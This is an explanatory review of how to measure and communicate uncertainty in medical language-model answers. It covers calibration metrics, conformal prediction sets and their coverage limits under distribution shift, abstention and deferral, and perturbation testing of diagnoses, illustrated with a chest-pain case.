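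A clinician may care most about answers that are both confident and wrong. Tahermazandarani and colleagues call the share of all answers that are confident and wrong the unsafe confident error rate. In the example, with a threshold of 90%, 28 of the 200 answers are confident and wrong, so the rate is 14%.

### Results on medical questions

The broadest comparison of the methods is *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026), which tested ten open models on 1,810 exam-style questions from eleven specialties. The models wrote out an answer and chose one of four options. Semantic entropy, based on ten runs per question, did best overall. For DeepSeek-R1-70B it had an AUROC of 0.84 and an ECE of 0.05, compared with 0.66 and 0.17 for the average token probability. In earlier work with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama models, repeated sampling also ranked answers best, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79,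 and stated confidence was too high.

Testoni and Calixto also tried a signal that needs only one run. They counted the tokens, questions and uses of "Wait" in a model's written reasoning, then fitted a formula to predict from these counts whether the answer was right. The AUROC was 0.79 and 0.77 on the two reasoning models they tested. Both scores were below those of semantic entropy, but the signal beat the token-probability methods on one model and matched the better of them on the other. Hospitals could use this signal only with a model whose reasoning they can see, and they would need cases with known answers to fit the formula.

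The averages don't show how much results differed between specialties. GPT-4.1, which the researchers tested separately, was right on 89% of cardiology questions and 90% of gastroenterology questions, but its semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.90 in cardiology and only 0.75 in gastroenterology. Low accuracy did not rule out good discrimination either. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest of the ten open models, had the best discrimination overall, though it got only about half of the obstetrics and gynecology questions right and its calibration was among the worst. A hospital would have to check a model's confidence separately in each specialty where it plans to use the model.

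*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, published by Omar, Agbareia and colleagues in May 2025, found that a model's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether its answer was right. Twelve models answered 655 licensing-exam questions and two rewordings of each, for a total of 1,965 questions. Average confidence was 76.1% when the models were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. Weaker models tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B was right 46% of the time with an average confidence of 76%, and it was slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. GPT-4o was right 74% of the time with an average confidence of 63%.

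Han, Shin and colleagues compared stated confidence with repeated sampling on newer models in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (June 2026). They ran 94 multiple-choice cases with ultrasound images 20 times each. They also tested a combined score, which multiplies the share of runs that chose an answer by the average confidence stated in those runs. If 14 of 20 runs named embolism with an average confidence of 80%, the combined score would be 56%. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of score.

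| Model | Confidence stated in the first run | Share of 20 runs that agreed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

With only 94 cases, each value could easily be off by 0.1, so most differences within a row may be due to chance. The exception is Gemini 3 Pro, whose stated confidence was almost useless but whose agreement across runs was informative. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, asking once worked at least as well as running the case 20 times.

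The combined score also had a lower ECE than the confidence stated in the first run, at 0.10 versus 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.19 versus 0.34 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of this gain may come from arithmetic, because multiplying two percentages below 100 always gives a result lower than either, which helps when both are too high. Twenty runs may be more than necessary, since each model's answers were about as consistent after 5.

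Other work on medical images found the same overconfidence. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) asked three models to rate their confidence from one to five. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the dermatologists on 67% of the diagnoses it rated five, and GPT-4o-mini on 47%, though agreement does not prove a diagnosis is right. All three models gave their leading diagnosis an average rating between 4.1 and 4.2, and the ratings hardly varied from case to case. They were also barely correlated with the dermatologists' confidence in the same cases (0.05 to 0.18). The paper advises against using these ratings to decide which cases need review.

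Confidence estimates from repeated sampling can also be too high. Byun and colleagues tested eight open models on questions about medical images, measured confidence by agreement across 20 runs, and found that all eight were overconfident. Qwen3-VL-32B had an average confidence of 95% but was right only 65% of the time, so it usually repeated its wrong answers. Larger models were not reliably better calibrated, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor most other changes to the prompt helped consistently.

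### Newer models and incomplete evidence

Some newer models state their confidence more cautiously. Tahermazandarani and colleagues found that GPT-5 was right on 82% to 84% of 500 medical exam questions and slightly underconfident, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were overconfident. But models don't improve steadily with each release. On the 200 non-medical questions of *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores of 15 models, at 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, had the worst, at 0.367. Five of the 15 did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing and honestly reporting the chance of being right.

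*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested still newer models, again on non-medical questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Nearly all its confidence scores were between 90 and 100, which left little room to distinguish doubtful answers from reliable ones. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was not. A hospital can't use these results to predict how either model would do on its patients, but they are reason enough not to assume that a stronger model will be well calibrated.

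A useful confidence score should also fall when the case is less clear. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, tested this with 45 constructed vignettes in which a patient's memory problems came from either Alzheimer-type disease or depression. The model, GPT-4.1 nano, averaged 85% confidence when the evidence was strong and clear, and 64% when it was evenly balanced and incomplete. When the findings moderately favored Alzheimer-type disease but some pointed to depression, confidence was still 73%, although the model was right in only 4 of 9 trials. Its AUROC over all the cases with a right answer was 0.88, so a model can have a good overall result and still be overconfident when the evidence conflicts, which is when a second opinion would be most welcome. This was a pilot with a small model, however, and nine trials are very few.

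### Correcting the scores afterwards

If a model is predictably overconfident, a hospital can correct its scores. In the 200-case example, the hospital could display 72% whenever the model states 90%, and 58% whenever it states 60%. On those same cases, the ECE would fall to zero and the Brier score would fall from 0.239 to 0.223. The AUROC would stay at 0.58 because the correction keeps the scores in the same order.

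Platt scaling does this with a smooth curve fitted to past cases with known answers. When Byun and colleagues applied it to the stated confidence of medium-sized models, the average ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.04 on open-ended questions and from 0.24 to 0.04 on questions with fixed options. No change of prompt reduced ECE nearly as much. As expected, the AUROC did not change, because a wrong answer that scored higher than a right one before scaling still scored higher afterward.

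Ranking answers more accurately by confidence requires new information. Byun and colleagues added a signal intended to show whether an answer depends on the image. Detectors of this kind change the image and compare the model's outputs before and after, since an answer that ignores the image may hardly change. With this signal, the AUROC rose by an average of 5.3 percentage points across the eight models.

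Retraining can also change the order. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained two models to tie their stated confidence to how often they answered correctly with the image, without it, and with altered answer options. On one benchmark, the retrained MedGemma-4B reached an AUROC of 0.93. A competing method reached only 0.69 but had a better ECE (0.05 against 0.18) because it kept nearly all its scores close to the average accuracy. On the hardest benchmark, where the models got only about 20% of the questions right, no method had an AUROC above about 0.51. If a model lacks the knowledge to answer most of a set of cases, its confidence probably can't show which few answers are right.

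A correction fitted to one hospital's cases may fail at another hospital or after the model is updated. The same past cases can also be used to build a prediction set, a list of possible answers with a stated limit on how often it omits the correct one, instead of a single answer with a score.

### Training a model to recognize insufficient evidence

Sometimes a clinician needs to know what information is missing more than how confident the model is. A patient's symptoms may fit an embolism well, but nobody can confirm it without a scan. The clinician can't tell from a score of 70% whether the doubt comes from the missing scan or from findings that suggest another diagnosis.

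Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, built ConfiDx to make this distinction. They define a diagnosis as uncertain when the record does not meet the established criteria for it. To create training examples, they collected hospital notes on heart, liver and hormonal diseases and the diagnostic criteria of professional associations. Software marked the passages in each note that met the criteria. The researchers then hid some of this evidence in half of the notes, and experts checked that the diagnosis had not changed. They trained four open models of 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to name the diagnosis, explain it, recognize when the evidence was insufficient and state what was missing.

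Before training, the models recognized uncertain cases with at most 6% accuracy. After training, their accuracy was 59% to 66%. It averaged 47% for diseases that were not in the training data and 50% for notes from another hospital system, so much of the skill carried over. The models still had difficulty explaining the uncertainty, with 21% to 25% accuracy even for diseases in the training data.

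The researchers also compared ConfiDx with large models on 20 published case reports. They gave each large model the right diagnosis and its criteria, and asked only whether the evidence was sufficient. Accuracy ranged from 45% for OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.0 to 65% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 80% to 90% for the ConfiDx models. Twenty cases are too few for a precise ranking, and the large models have since had several successors.

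In a further test on 200 notes, medical experts working alone did better than ConfiDx at all four tasks. With its help, they improved by 10.7% at recognizing uncertainty and 26.3% at explaining it, but their diagnoses were not substantially more accurate. ConfiDx seems more useful here for checking whether evidence is missing than for providing a second diagnosis.

The experts' diagnoses were part of ConfiDx's input, so it was not an independent check either. Without them, the ConfiDx models correctly diagnosed only 26% to 29% of cases in the full set of notes from which these 200 came. With them, ConfiDx agreed with 148 of the experts' 162 correct diagnoses, so it was right in at least 74% of the 200 cases. Much of that accuracy probably came from the experts, but ConfiDx was not simply copying them, since it disagreed with 28 of their 38 wrong diagnoses.

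## Prediction sets, coverage guarantees and abstention

Conformal prediction uses past cases with known answers to determine how many diagnoses a prediction set must list so that it contains the right one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. A hospital can state this confidence bound in advance and check it afterwards.

### Building a set from past cases

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain it step by step in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. The method scores how poorly each possible diagnosis fits the model's output. If the model gives every condition on its list a percentage, whether stated or counted from repeated runs, the score can be 100 minus that percentage, so a diagnosis at 70% scores 30 and one at 5% scores 95.

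1. Choose an error rate α, the share of cases in which the set may miss the right diagnosis.
2. Run the model on *n* past cases with known diagnoses that played no part in its training. For each case, record the score of the diagnosis that proved right.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new patient, keep every diagnosis that scores at or below the threshold.

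Suppose a hospital has 19 past cases of chest pain and accepts an error rate of 10%. The threshold is the 18th-lowest score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. The sorted scores are 4, 6, 9, 11, 15, 18, 22, 25, 31, 36, 40, 47, 52, 58, 64, 71, 79, 88 and 97, so the threshold is 88. The set therefore keeps every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 12%.

For the woman with chest pain after a long flight, the model gives pulmonary embolism 70%, muscle strain 15%, pneumonia 8% and inflammation around the heart 4%. Her set contains embolism and muscle strain. If the hospital accepted an error rate of only 5%, the threshold would be the 19th score, 97, and her set would also include pneumonia and inflammation around the heart.

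The method works because, if the new case is like the old ones, the score for its correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked with the 19 past scores. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 lowest, in which case the set includes the correct diagnosis. With fewer than nine past cases, a 90% target would require a position beyond the end of the list of past scores, so the set would have to include every possible diagnosis.

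The coverage guarantee holds even if the model's percentages are inaccurate, but the sets become long if they are poor. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case of scores that are random noise, where the set is a random sample of diagnoses just large enough to reach the target coverage. A hospital therefore has to check the length of the sets as well as their coverage, because a list of fifteen conditions may meet the target but gives a clinician little help.

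### What 90% coverage means

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the past cases and the new one is equally probable. A hospital can easily violate this without noticing, for example by using only past patients whose diagnosis a scan confirmed. Doctors order scans for patients who worry them, so these cases will differ from patients with chest pain in general. A new model version or a reworded prompt also changes the scores, so the hospital then has to set the threshold again.

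Even when exchangeability holds, 90% is an average over patients, not the chance that this woman's set contains her diagnosis. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that, in general, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual patient. In their example, the sets always contain the right answer for 90% of people and never for the other 10%, yet coverage is exactly 90%.

Prediction sets can have high overall coverage and still miss the patients with the most dangerous disease. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients with chest pain have an embolism. Sets that always omitted embolism but included the correct diagnosis for everyone else would have 97% coverage. One remedy is to give embolism its own threshold, calibrated only on past patients who had one, so that the set includes it for at least 90% of patients who have it. But at this rate, a hospital would need records of about 3,300 patients with chest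 pain to find 100 with an embolism.

Coverage can also differ between short and long sets. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients get a set with a single diagnosis, which is right for 510 of them, and the other 400 get longer sets that include the right diagnosis for 390. Overall coverage is 90%, but the single-diagnosis sets are wrong 15% of the time. Clinicians are most likely to act on those sets, so a hospital should check their coverage separately.

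For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the woman has a clot, the set can contain "clot," "no clot," both or neither. A set with both answers means the model can't rule out either at the chosen error rate. The set does not give an interval for her risk, such as 10% to 20%. Past cases show who had a clot but not each patient's true risk, so no one can check such an interval case by case.

### How many past cases a hospital needs

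The 90% is also an average over the past cases a hospital might happen to have collected. If many hospitals followed the same steps, each with its own cases, some would end up with a threshold that was too strict and others with one that was too loose. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the coverage that a hospital would actually obtain over many future patients:

coverage ~ Beta(n+1−l, l), where l = ⌊(n+1)α⌋

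The brackets around (*n*+1)α mean rounding down. At a 90% target, the standard deviation of true coverage is about 6.5 percentage points with 19 past cases, 3 points with 100 and 1 point with 1,000. If hospitals each used 19 cases, about one in twelve would have true coverage below 80% and would not know it. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 cases for most purposes, which usually keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

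A thousand cases with reliable diagnoses is a lot for one department, and each group that gets its own threshold needs that many. A stricter coverage target also requires more cases. At 99% coverage, a hospital with fewer than 99 past cases would have to list every diagnosis.

### When the right diagnosis never appears

Conformal prediction suits multiple-choice questions because the right answer is always among the options. Ke, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, scored each option by how often a model chose it in repeated runs. With four small open models, the resulting prediction sets kept the average error within the chosen limit.

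When a model answers in free text, the only candidates are the diagnoses it produces. If twenty runs on the woman's notes yield only muscle strain, pneumonia and a cracked rib, no threshold can put embolism in her set. The usual method also needs the score of the right diagnosis in every past case, but a diagnosis that the model never produced has no score.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, deal with this by first working out which targets are possible. They run the model a fixed number of times on each past case and count the cases in which no run gave an acceptable answer. Each of these counts as an error whatever the threshold. The method then looks for the strictest threshold at which

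(misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

A miss is any past case whose set lacks the right answer, either because the model never produced it or because the threshold removed it. The extra 1 is there because the new case might also be a miss.

Suppose a hospital has 200 past cases, and in 30 of them the right diagnosis never appeared in twenty runs. Even if the sets kept every answer, the left-hand side would be 31/201, or 15.4%, so the hospital could promise 84% coverage but not 90%. If the right diagnosis had been missing in only 12 cases, a 90% target would be possible, and the threshold could remove the right diagnosis in up to seven more.

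Li and colleagues tested the method on six question sets, using five open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Two of the sets were medical exams with the answer options removed. Coverage generally fell short when the target error rate was below the lowest achievable rate, and met the target otherwise. More runs per question made stricter targets possible, but each additional run helped less.

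The results also depend on what counts as the same answer. Software accepted an answer if its wording was similar enough to the reference, and changing the required similarity changed the coverage. This could be a serious weakness for diagnoses, because "a clot in a leg vein" and "a clot in a lung artery" are similar phrases for different emergencies. A hospital would need clinicians to check a sample of the matches.

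The shortfall can be large. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, drew 50 answers to each of about 2,100 general-knowledge questions, using open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Average coverage was 65% against a target of 90%, because the right answer was often missing from all 50. A larger model helped only a little, as the right answer appeared at least once for 61% of questions with Qwen3-8B and 66% with Qwen3-32B. These were not medical questions, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably miss fewer answers.

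Azizi also tried adding to some sets a warning that the right answer might be missing. If a warning counts as a success whenever the answer is missing, coverage rises to 92%. But the warning appeared on 46% of questions, and the answer was missing in only 57% of those. Without the ordinary coverage and the share of questions with a warning, the 92% makes it look as if the model's answers had improved.

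A hospital could also make the question partly closed by asking the model to score a fixed list of dangerous conditions, such as embolism and heart attack, for every patient with chest pain. The model would also score any other conditions it suggests. Every listed condition would then have a score, but the model could still miss a rare disease that isn't on the list.

Not having token probabilities may not be a great disadvantage here. Ashby, Nguyen and Luo reviewed 106 studies of conformal prediction with language models in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*. On average, methods that relied on other signals, such as agreement between runs, had smaller coverage errors and smaller prediction sets than methods based on token probabilities, especially for open-ended questions. The reviewers had expected the opposite. The studies used different models and tasks, so the averages can't explain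 the difference.

### When the patients change

If a hospital's patients stop resembling its past cases, the guarantee no longer applies, and coverage can fall sharply. The most striking medical example comes from kidney disease and involves conventional statistical classifiers rather than language models, but the guarantee rests on the same assumption for both.

Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five classifiers to recognize chronic kidney disease in the records of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India. The study used 60 of these patients' records to set the conformal thresholds. On 61 other patients from the same hospital, four of the five classifiers met the 90% coverage target and the fifth reached 80%. On 97 patients from a Boston hospital, coverage was between 21% and 25%.

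The test was deliberately harsh. In the Indian data, 62.5% of patients had kidney disease, compared with 24% in Boston. Seven of the 24 measurements were missing from the Boston records and were replaced with typical values from the Indian patients. All five classifiers had perfectly separated Indian patients with kidney disease from those without it (an AUROC of 1.00), but in Boston they did about as well as random guessing.

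Coverage fell partly because the thresholds were set on patients who were easy to classify, so the sets stayed short when they should have grown. Poor predictions alone don't explain the loss, since even a classifier that guesses at random can reach 90% coverage by listing both answers for most patients. With logistic regression, each of the 97 Boston patients got a set with exactly one answer, which would have looked confident to a clinician. Only 23 of those sets were right. Exactly 23 of the patients had kidney disease, so telling every patient that they had it would have given the same number of correct answers.

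It is hard to predict how much coverage will fall. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight business tasks from one supply-chain dataset before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. All eight went through the same disruption, but coverage fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points. Standard statistical tests detected a change in the data for every task, including the one whose coverage hardly moved, so they could not distinguish harmless changes from disastrous ones.

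Coverage tended to fall most when a classifier relied heavily on a single input. Lee proposes measuring this reliance before a system goes into use. But the link was much weaker for neural networks, so the measure probably wouldn't transfer to language models.

Hospitals differ in which measurements they record, and patients with and without a given measurement may need different thresholds. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in predictions of intensive-care deaths, using 106,488 records from 82 hospitals and a second set from six units of one hospital. The researchers chose a measurement that some sites recorded far more often than others, and set one threshold for patients who had it and another for those who did not.

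This brought coverage closer to the target in the worse of the two groups for all three types of classifier and both sets of records, with a median improvement of 1.9 percentage points. But when the researchers analyzed each hospital separately, the improvement was smaller, and one classifier did slightly worse than before. Combining hospitals had hidden errors, because coverage that was too low at one could cancel coverage that was too high at another. A vendor's average coverage across many hospitals is therefore weak evidence of the coverage at any one of them.

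Correcting coverage for one grouping can also make it worse for another. In a study by You and colleagues, setting separate thresholds for patients who died and patients who survived widened one classifier's average gap between actual and target coverage from 6 to 9 percentage points in the worse of the two measurement groups.

Retraining the classifier on recent data is another possible remedy. In Lee's study it recovered about 19 percentage points of coverage, though this could be due to chance given the number of comparisons. Adaptive methods adjust the threshold as new outcomes arrive. They restored average coverage after severe changes, but the sets became much less informative. They also need prompt feedback, which is hard to get in diagnosis. A hospital may learn within hours that a scan found a clot, but it may never learn about a clot in a patient it sent home without a scan.

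The most dependable safeguard is probably to keep checking coverage on recent local cases. At a 90% target, about 10 of the last 100 confirmed diagnoses should fall outside their prediction sets. If 20 do, chance is unlikely to be the reason, and the hospital should stop quoting 90% coverage until it has set a new threshold.

### Declining to answer and handing over

A very long prediction set is a reason to abstain, which means declining to answer because the evidence is too weak. Abstaining does less harm in a second opinion than it would if the model were deciding alone, because the patient already has a clinician. But the clinician has to know that the model abstained. If a check that runs in the background shows nothing in these cases, the clinician may take that for approval, so it needs a separate signal for "no opinion."

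Deferral sends uncertain cases to a person. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) presents a system that reads medical reports and estimates the probability *p* that a disorder is present. It measures confidence as 2·|p − 0.5|, so a probability of 60% gives a confidence of 0.2 and a probability of 95% gives 0.9. The model handles confident cases itself and passes the rest to a person, along with its main reason for thinking the disorder is present and its main reason against.

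This formula gives the lowest confidence at a probability of 50%, which can be the wrong point for a dangerous disease. If the woman's chance of an embolism were 15%, the confidence would be 0.7, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 would classify her as a confident negative, though she would still need a test. The threshold for referring a case to a person should depend on the harm of each kind of error as well as on the model's uncertainty.

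In a pilot study, 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none specialists in spinal disorders, judged the 30 spinal scan reports the model was least certain about. They answered first and saw the model's reasons only if they disagreed with it, so they had no prompt to reconsider when they and the model made the same mistake.

Conformal methods can also limit the share of errors among the answers that a system accepts without review. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, applied them to facts that language models had extracted from medical documents. On US drug labels, GPT-4.1 made errors in 2.3% of its extractions overall, so a 5% limit appeared to allow all of them to be accepted without review. But keeping errors below 5% within each section of the labels would require people to review 42% of the extractions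 about contraindications, 60% of those about drug interactions and all of those about use in children.

On chest X-ray reports, with a limit of 10%, the system sent 20% of Llama 4 Maverick's extractions to human review and 59% of GPT-4.1's. The two models were about equally accurate, but Llama's confidence scores better separated right extractions from wrong ones. Better separation can therefore save a lot of human work even when the model is no more accurate. For both models, all extractions of uncertain findings, which radiologists express in phrases such as "cannot exclude," needed human review.

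Even after this filtering, 12% to 13% of the accepted extractions were wrong, slightly above the 10% limit. Shrestha and Kim had chosen the lowest threshold that met the limit on one half of the data, without the small allowance for chance that the (*n*+1) in the standard method provides. Whether a stated error limit holds depends on the procedure used to set the threshold, so a hospital should test it on cases that were not used in that procedure.

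Any rule that withholds some cases changes the group to which the coverage guarantee applies. If a hospital discards opinions that have large prediction sets or fail a perturbation test, it has to measure coverage again on the opinions that remain.

### Whether models abstain when they should

Instead of using a threshold, a hospital could rely on the model itself to decline. Guo, Yan and colleagues tested this with 17 models in *CLEAR* (2026). They took multiple-choice questions from three medical sources and replaced the right answer with an option to decline. The hardest source was a set of real cases that the JAMA journals publish as challenges for doctors.

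On these cases, with three wrong answers still on offer, GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" about 50% of the time. In separate tests that worded the option to decline differently, it chose "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. In all the remaining cases it picked a wrong answer. Choosing among the four options at random would mean declining 25% of the time, so GPT-5.2 did no better than chance with the last two wordings.

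Guo and colleagues also offered "none of the above" and "I don't know" together, and GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases. Adding that option still changed its other answers. On the hard cases, its share of wrong answers rose by 3 percentage points when it answered directly, but fell by 6 points when it reasoned step by step first. A hospital could not have predicted these effects of the wording and the prompting method.

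Larger models were better at finding the right answer when it was there, but improved less at declining to answer when it wasn't. Written reasoning did not solve the problem. On the hard cases, it raised the rate of declining by an average of 2.4 points across the models and lowered accuracy by 2 points. OpenAI has since released newer models, so a hospital should repeat the test on the model it plans to use.

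A model's uncertainty may also respond to the wrong things. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used the size of conformal sets to measure uncertainty on medical exam questions. In one version they removed key facts from the question, and in another they added an option to abstain. For most models, the extra option enlarged the sets much more than the missing facts did, although one would expect the missing facts to matter more, since the question may have no clear answer without them. Part of the increase may occur simply because the set has one more option to include. But if a set barely grows when essential findings are missing, its size is a poor warning that the evidence is too weak.

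### What multiple-choice results show about practice

Coverage is easier to achieve on multiple-choice tests than in practice. The right answer is always listed, so a model can't miss it by failing to generate it. Questions from one exam are also more alike than patients in different hospitals or years, and each has an agreed answer. Reaching 90% coverage on exam questions shows that the calculation works, but not that the same threshold would give 90% coverage for a hospital's own patients.

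For abstention, the bias may be in the opposite direction. In *CLEAR*, the models had to choose from options that did not include the right diagnosis, whereas in an ordinary request for a second opinion, a model can name any disease. If the woman's options omitted pulmonary embolism, a model restricted to them could not give that diagnosis, but in free text it might list it first. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their question format doesn't fully match open-ended clinical decisions. They also didn't examine how close the wrong options were to the right one, and some may have been reasonable answers to a clinician's next question.

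Clinicians commonly ask questions that closely resemble the test. "Is this muscle strain, pneumonia or a cracked rib?" is a multiple-choice question, and the right answer may not be among the options. The results suggest that a model will often pick one of the three instead of rejecting the list. The clinician can avoid this by giving the findings and asking an open question. The model can then name a diagnosis the clinician left out, such as pulmonary embolism, though it may still miss it.

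## How to design and read a perturbation test

A perturbation test can show what the model's opinion of one patient depends on, which coverage can't show because it is an average over many patients. In an invariance test, an edit to the case should leave the opinion unchanged, and in a sensitivity test it should change the opinion. A model has to pass both kinds, because one that answered "pulmonary embolism" for every patient would pass every invariance test.

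The procedure has five steps:

1. List the findings that carry the opinion.
2. Write invariance and sensitivity tests for those findings.
3. Have clinicians confirm the expected response to each change before anyone runs the model.
4. Run the original and altered cases repeatedly, with the same model version and settings.
5. Compare the answers on a measure chosen in advance, such as the share of runs that rank embolism first.

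### Listing the findings and writing the changes

Suzuki's repeated requests showed that a model can reach the same verdict while citing different evidence. To learn which findings matter for the woman with chest pain after a long flight, removing findings and seeing how the model's answer changes is therefore safer than relying on its explanation.

Removing them one at a time can mislead. Suppose the model ranks embolism first in 70% of runs on the full notes, 60% without the flight, 55% without the swollen calf and 15% without either. Neither finding seems to matter much alone, because the other one is nearly enough to keep embolism on top. The joint effect is

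both − calf only − flight only + neither = 70 − 60 − 55 + 15 = −30

The negative result means that the two findings overlap. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) measured such effects in five small open models, using a preference score based on token probabilities. Covering every combination of eight findings takes 255 altered prompts per case. Testing single findings takes only 9, but it captured 18% of the strength found by testing up to three findings at a time, which takes 93. Adding pairs raised that to 46% and takes 37 prompts in total. A hospital could reasonably test single findings, plus the pairs that a clinician expects to work together.

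Each change should be as small as possible. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) uses six operations (negate, remove, insert, intensify, weaken and replace) and leaves the rest of the case unchanged. A small change may still need several edits, which *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) allows when a record repeats a fact or contains a statement that would contradict the change. For example, if the woman's history no longer mentions the flight but the triage note still begins "after landing," the model can still infer that she flew.

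Removing a finding is also different from denying it. Liao and colleagues point out that deleting "no chest pain" from a record does not assert that the patient has chest pain. If the woman's notes no longer mention her calf, the model has no information about whether it is swollen. If they state that both calves are normal, the model has evidence against a clot in the leg, and its confidence in embolism should fall further.

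The woman's tests might look like this:

| Change to the notes | Expected response |
|---|---|
| Typing errors in ordinary words | None |
| A more anxious tone | None |
| The same findings in reverse order | None |
| Swollen calf and flight removed | Embolism ranks lower but stays on the list |
| "Both calves are normal" replaces the swollen calf | Embolism ranks lower still |
| "Man" replaces "woman" | Disputed |

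Even simple changes need care because they can alter the case. A typing error can turn "no fever" into "fever", and reordering the details can make the pain seem to start before the flight. For changes in tone, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, allowed at most one or two intensifying words per sentence and no capital letters, so that the patient sounded more emphatic without reporting new symptoms.

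Sensitivity tests can also add or replace evidence. For *MamaBench* (2026), a set of paired cases in maternal and child health, three medical specialists made the fewest changes needed to shift the diagnosis. They substituted symptoms, made them more severe, altered risk factors or timing, or introduced a second condition. In the woman's case, a week of fever and a cough with phlegm could replace the calf finding and the flight, and the model should then rate pneumonia as more likely.

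### Agreeing on the right response

Clinicians need to check the changes because even careful editing produces some faulty cases. In *MedEinst* (2026), Chen, Zhu and colleagues used software to replace the decisive finding in thousands of cases, changing the correct diagnosis to a competing disease. Three language models screened the pairs of original and edited cases. Four physicians then checked 1,500 of the pairs and found that 3.9% did not meet their standards.

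An automated check of plausibility can't replace this review. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model tried to change the answer to a question by turning a 24-year-old man into a woman. An automated judge rated the edit 5 out of 5 for plausibility, but the answer stayed the same. Another question asked for a loading dose of the blood thinner heparin. Doubling the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg changed the answer, but that edit scored only 4.

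*Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (Wu, E and Chen, 2026) proposes a stricter check for conventional risk models, which would also suit language models. Each expected response needs a source, such as a guideline, and at least 80% agreement among two or three physicians, which means all of them must agree. Data from real patients should show the expected direction. The size of the change must be medically plausible, and the test needs a tolerance for how far the output may move.

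Another approach is to have physicians judge the altered cases too. Gourabathina and colleagues had three physicians assess each version, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. They then repeated their analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same. This shows whether a model changes its advice when doctors do not, even without proof that the edit was medically irrelevant. But the verdicts were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the patient needed a visit, so the physicians' reasoning could have changed even when their verdict did not.

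Tone may affect doctors too. In the same work, individual physicians' decisions about tests and referrals matched the majority verdict on the original case 92% of the time when the wording was unaltered and 84% of the time when it was more emphatic. The emphatic cases came from only two of the four sources, so the groups are not fully comparable. Still, a hospital should check, rather than assume, that tone ought to make no difference.

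Clinicians also need to review the results, because a surprising effect is not always an error. Liao and colleagues asked five medically trained reviewers to judge 130 strong effects without knowing which model had produced them. The reviewers judged 111 valid, 11 invalid and 8 questionable. In one of the invalid effects, the absence of recent travel made a model favor a diagnosis of an asthma attack.

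### When the right response is disputed

The patient's sex is the hardest common detail to perturb, because changing it can change the right answer. In *LLM Sensitivity Evaluation Framework for Clinical Diagnosis* (2025), Yan, Fu and colleagues swapped the patient's sex in 3,965 exam questions, and medical experts reviewed the answers. The right answer changed in 378 questions (nearly 10%). Some swaps made the question contradictory, for example by giving the patient an organ that didn't match the new sex, so the researchers added the option "The question contains inconsistency." Removing the patient's sex instead of swapping it changed the right answer in only 4 of about 3,961 comparable questions.

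The woman's case shows why doctors might disagree. Estrogen tablets raise the risk of clots, so if her notes mentioned them, changing "woman" to "man" would make the case incoherent or alter the risk. Her notes don't mention them, but a doctor might still consider hormone treatment in a woman of 58 and not in a man. That makes a small shift in the ranking defensible, but a large one would still be hard to justify.

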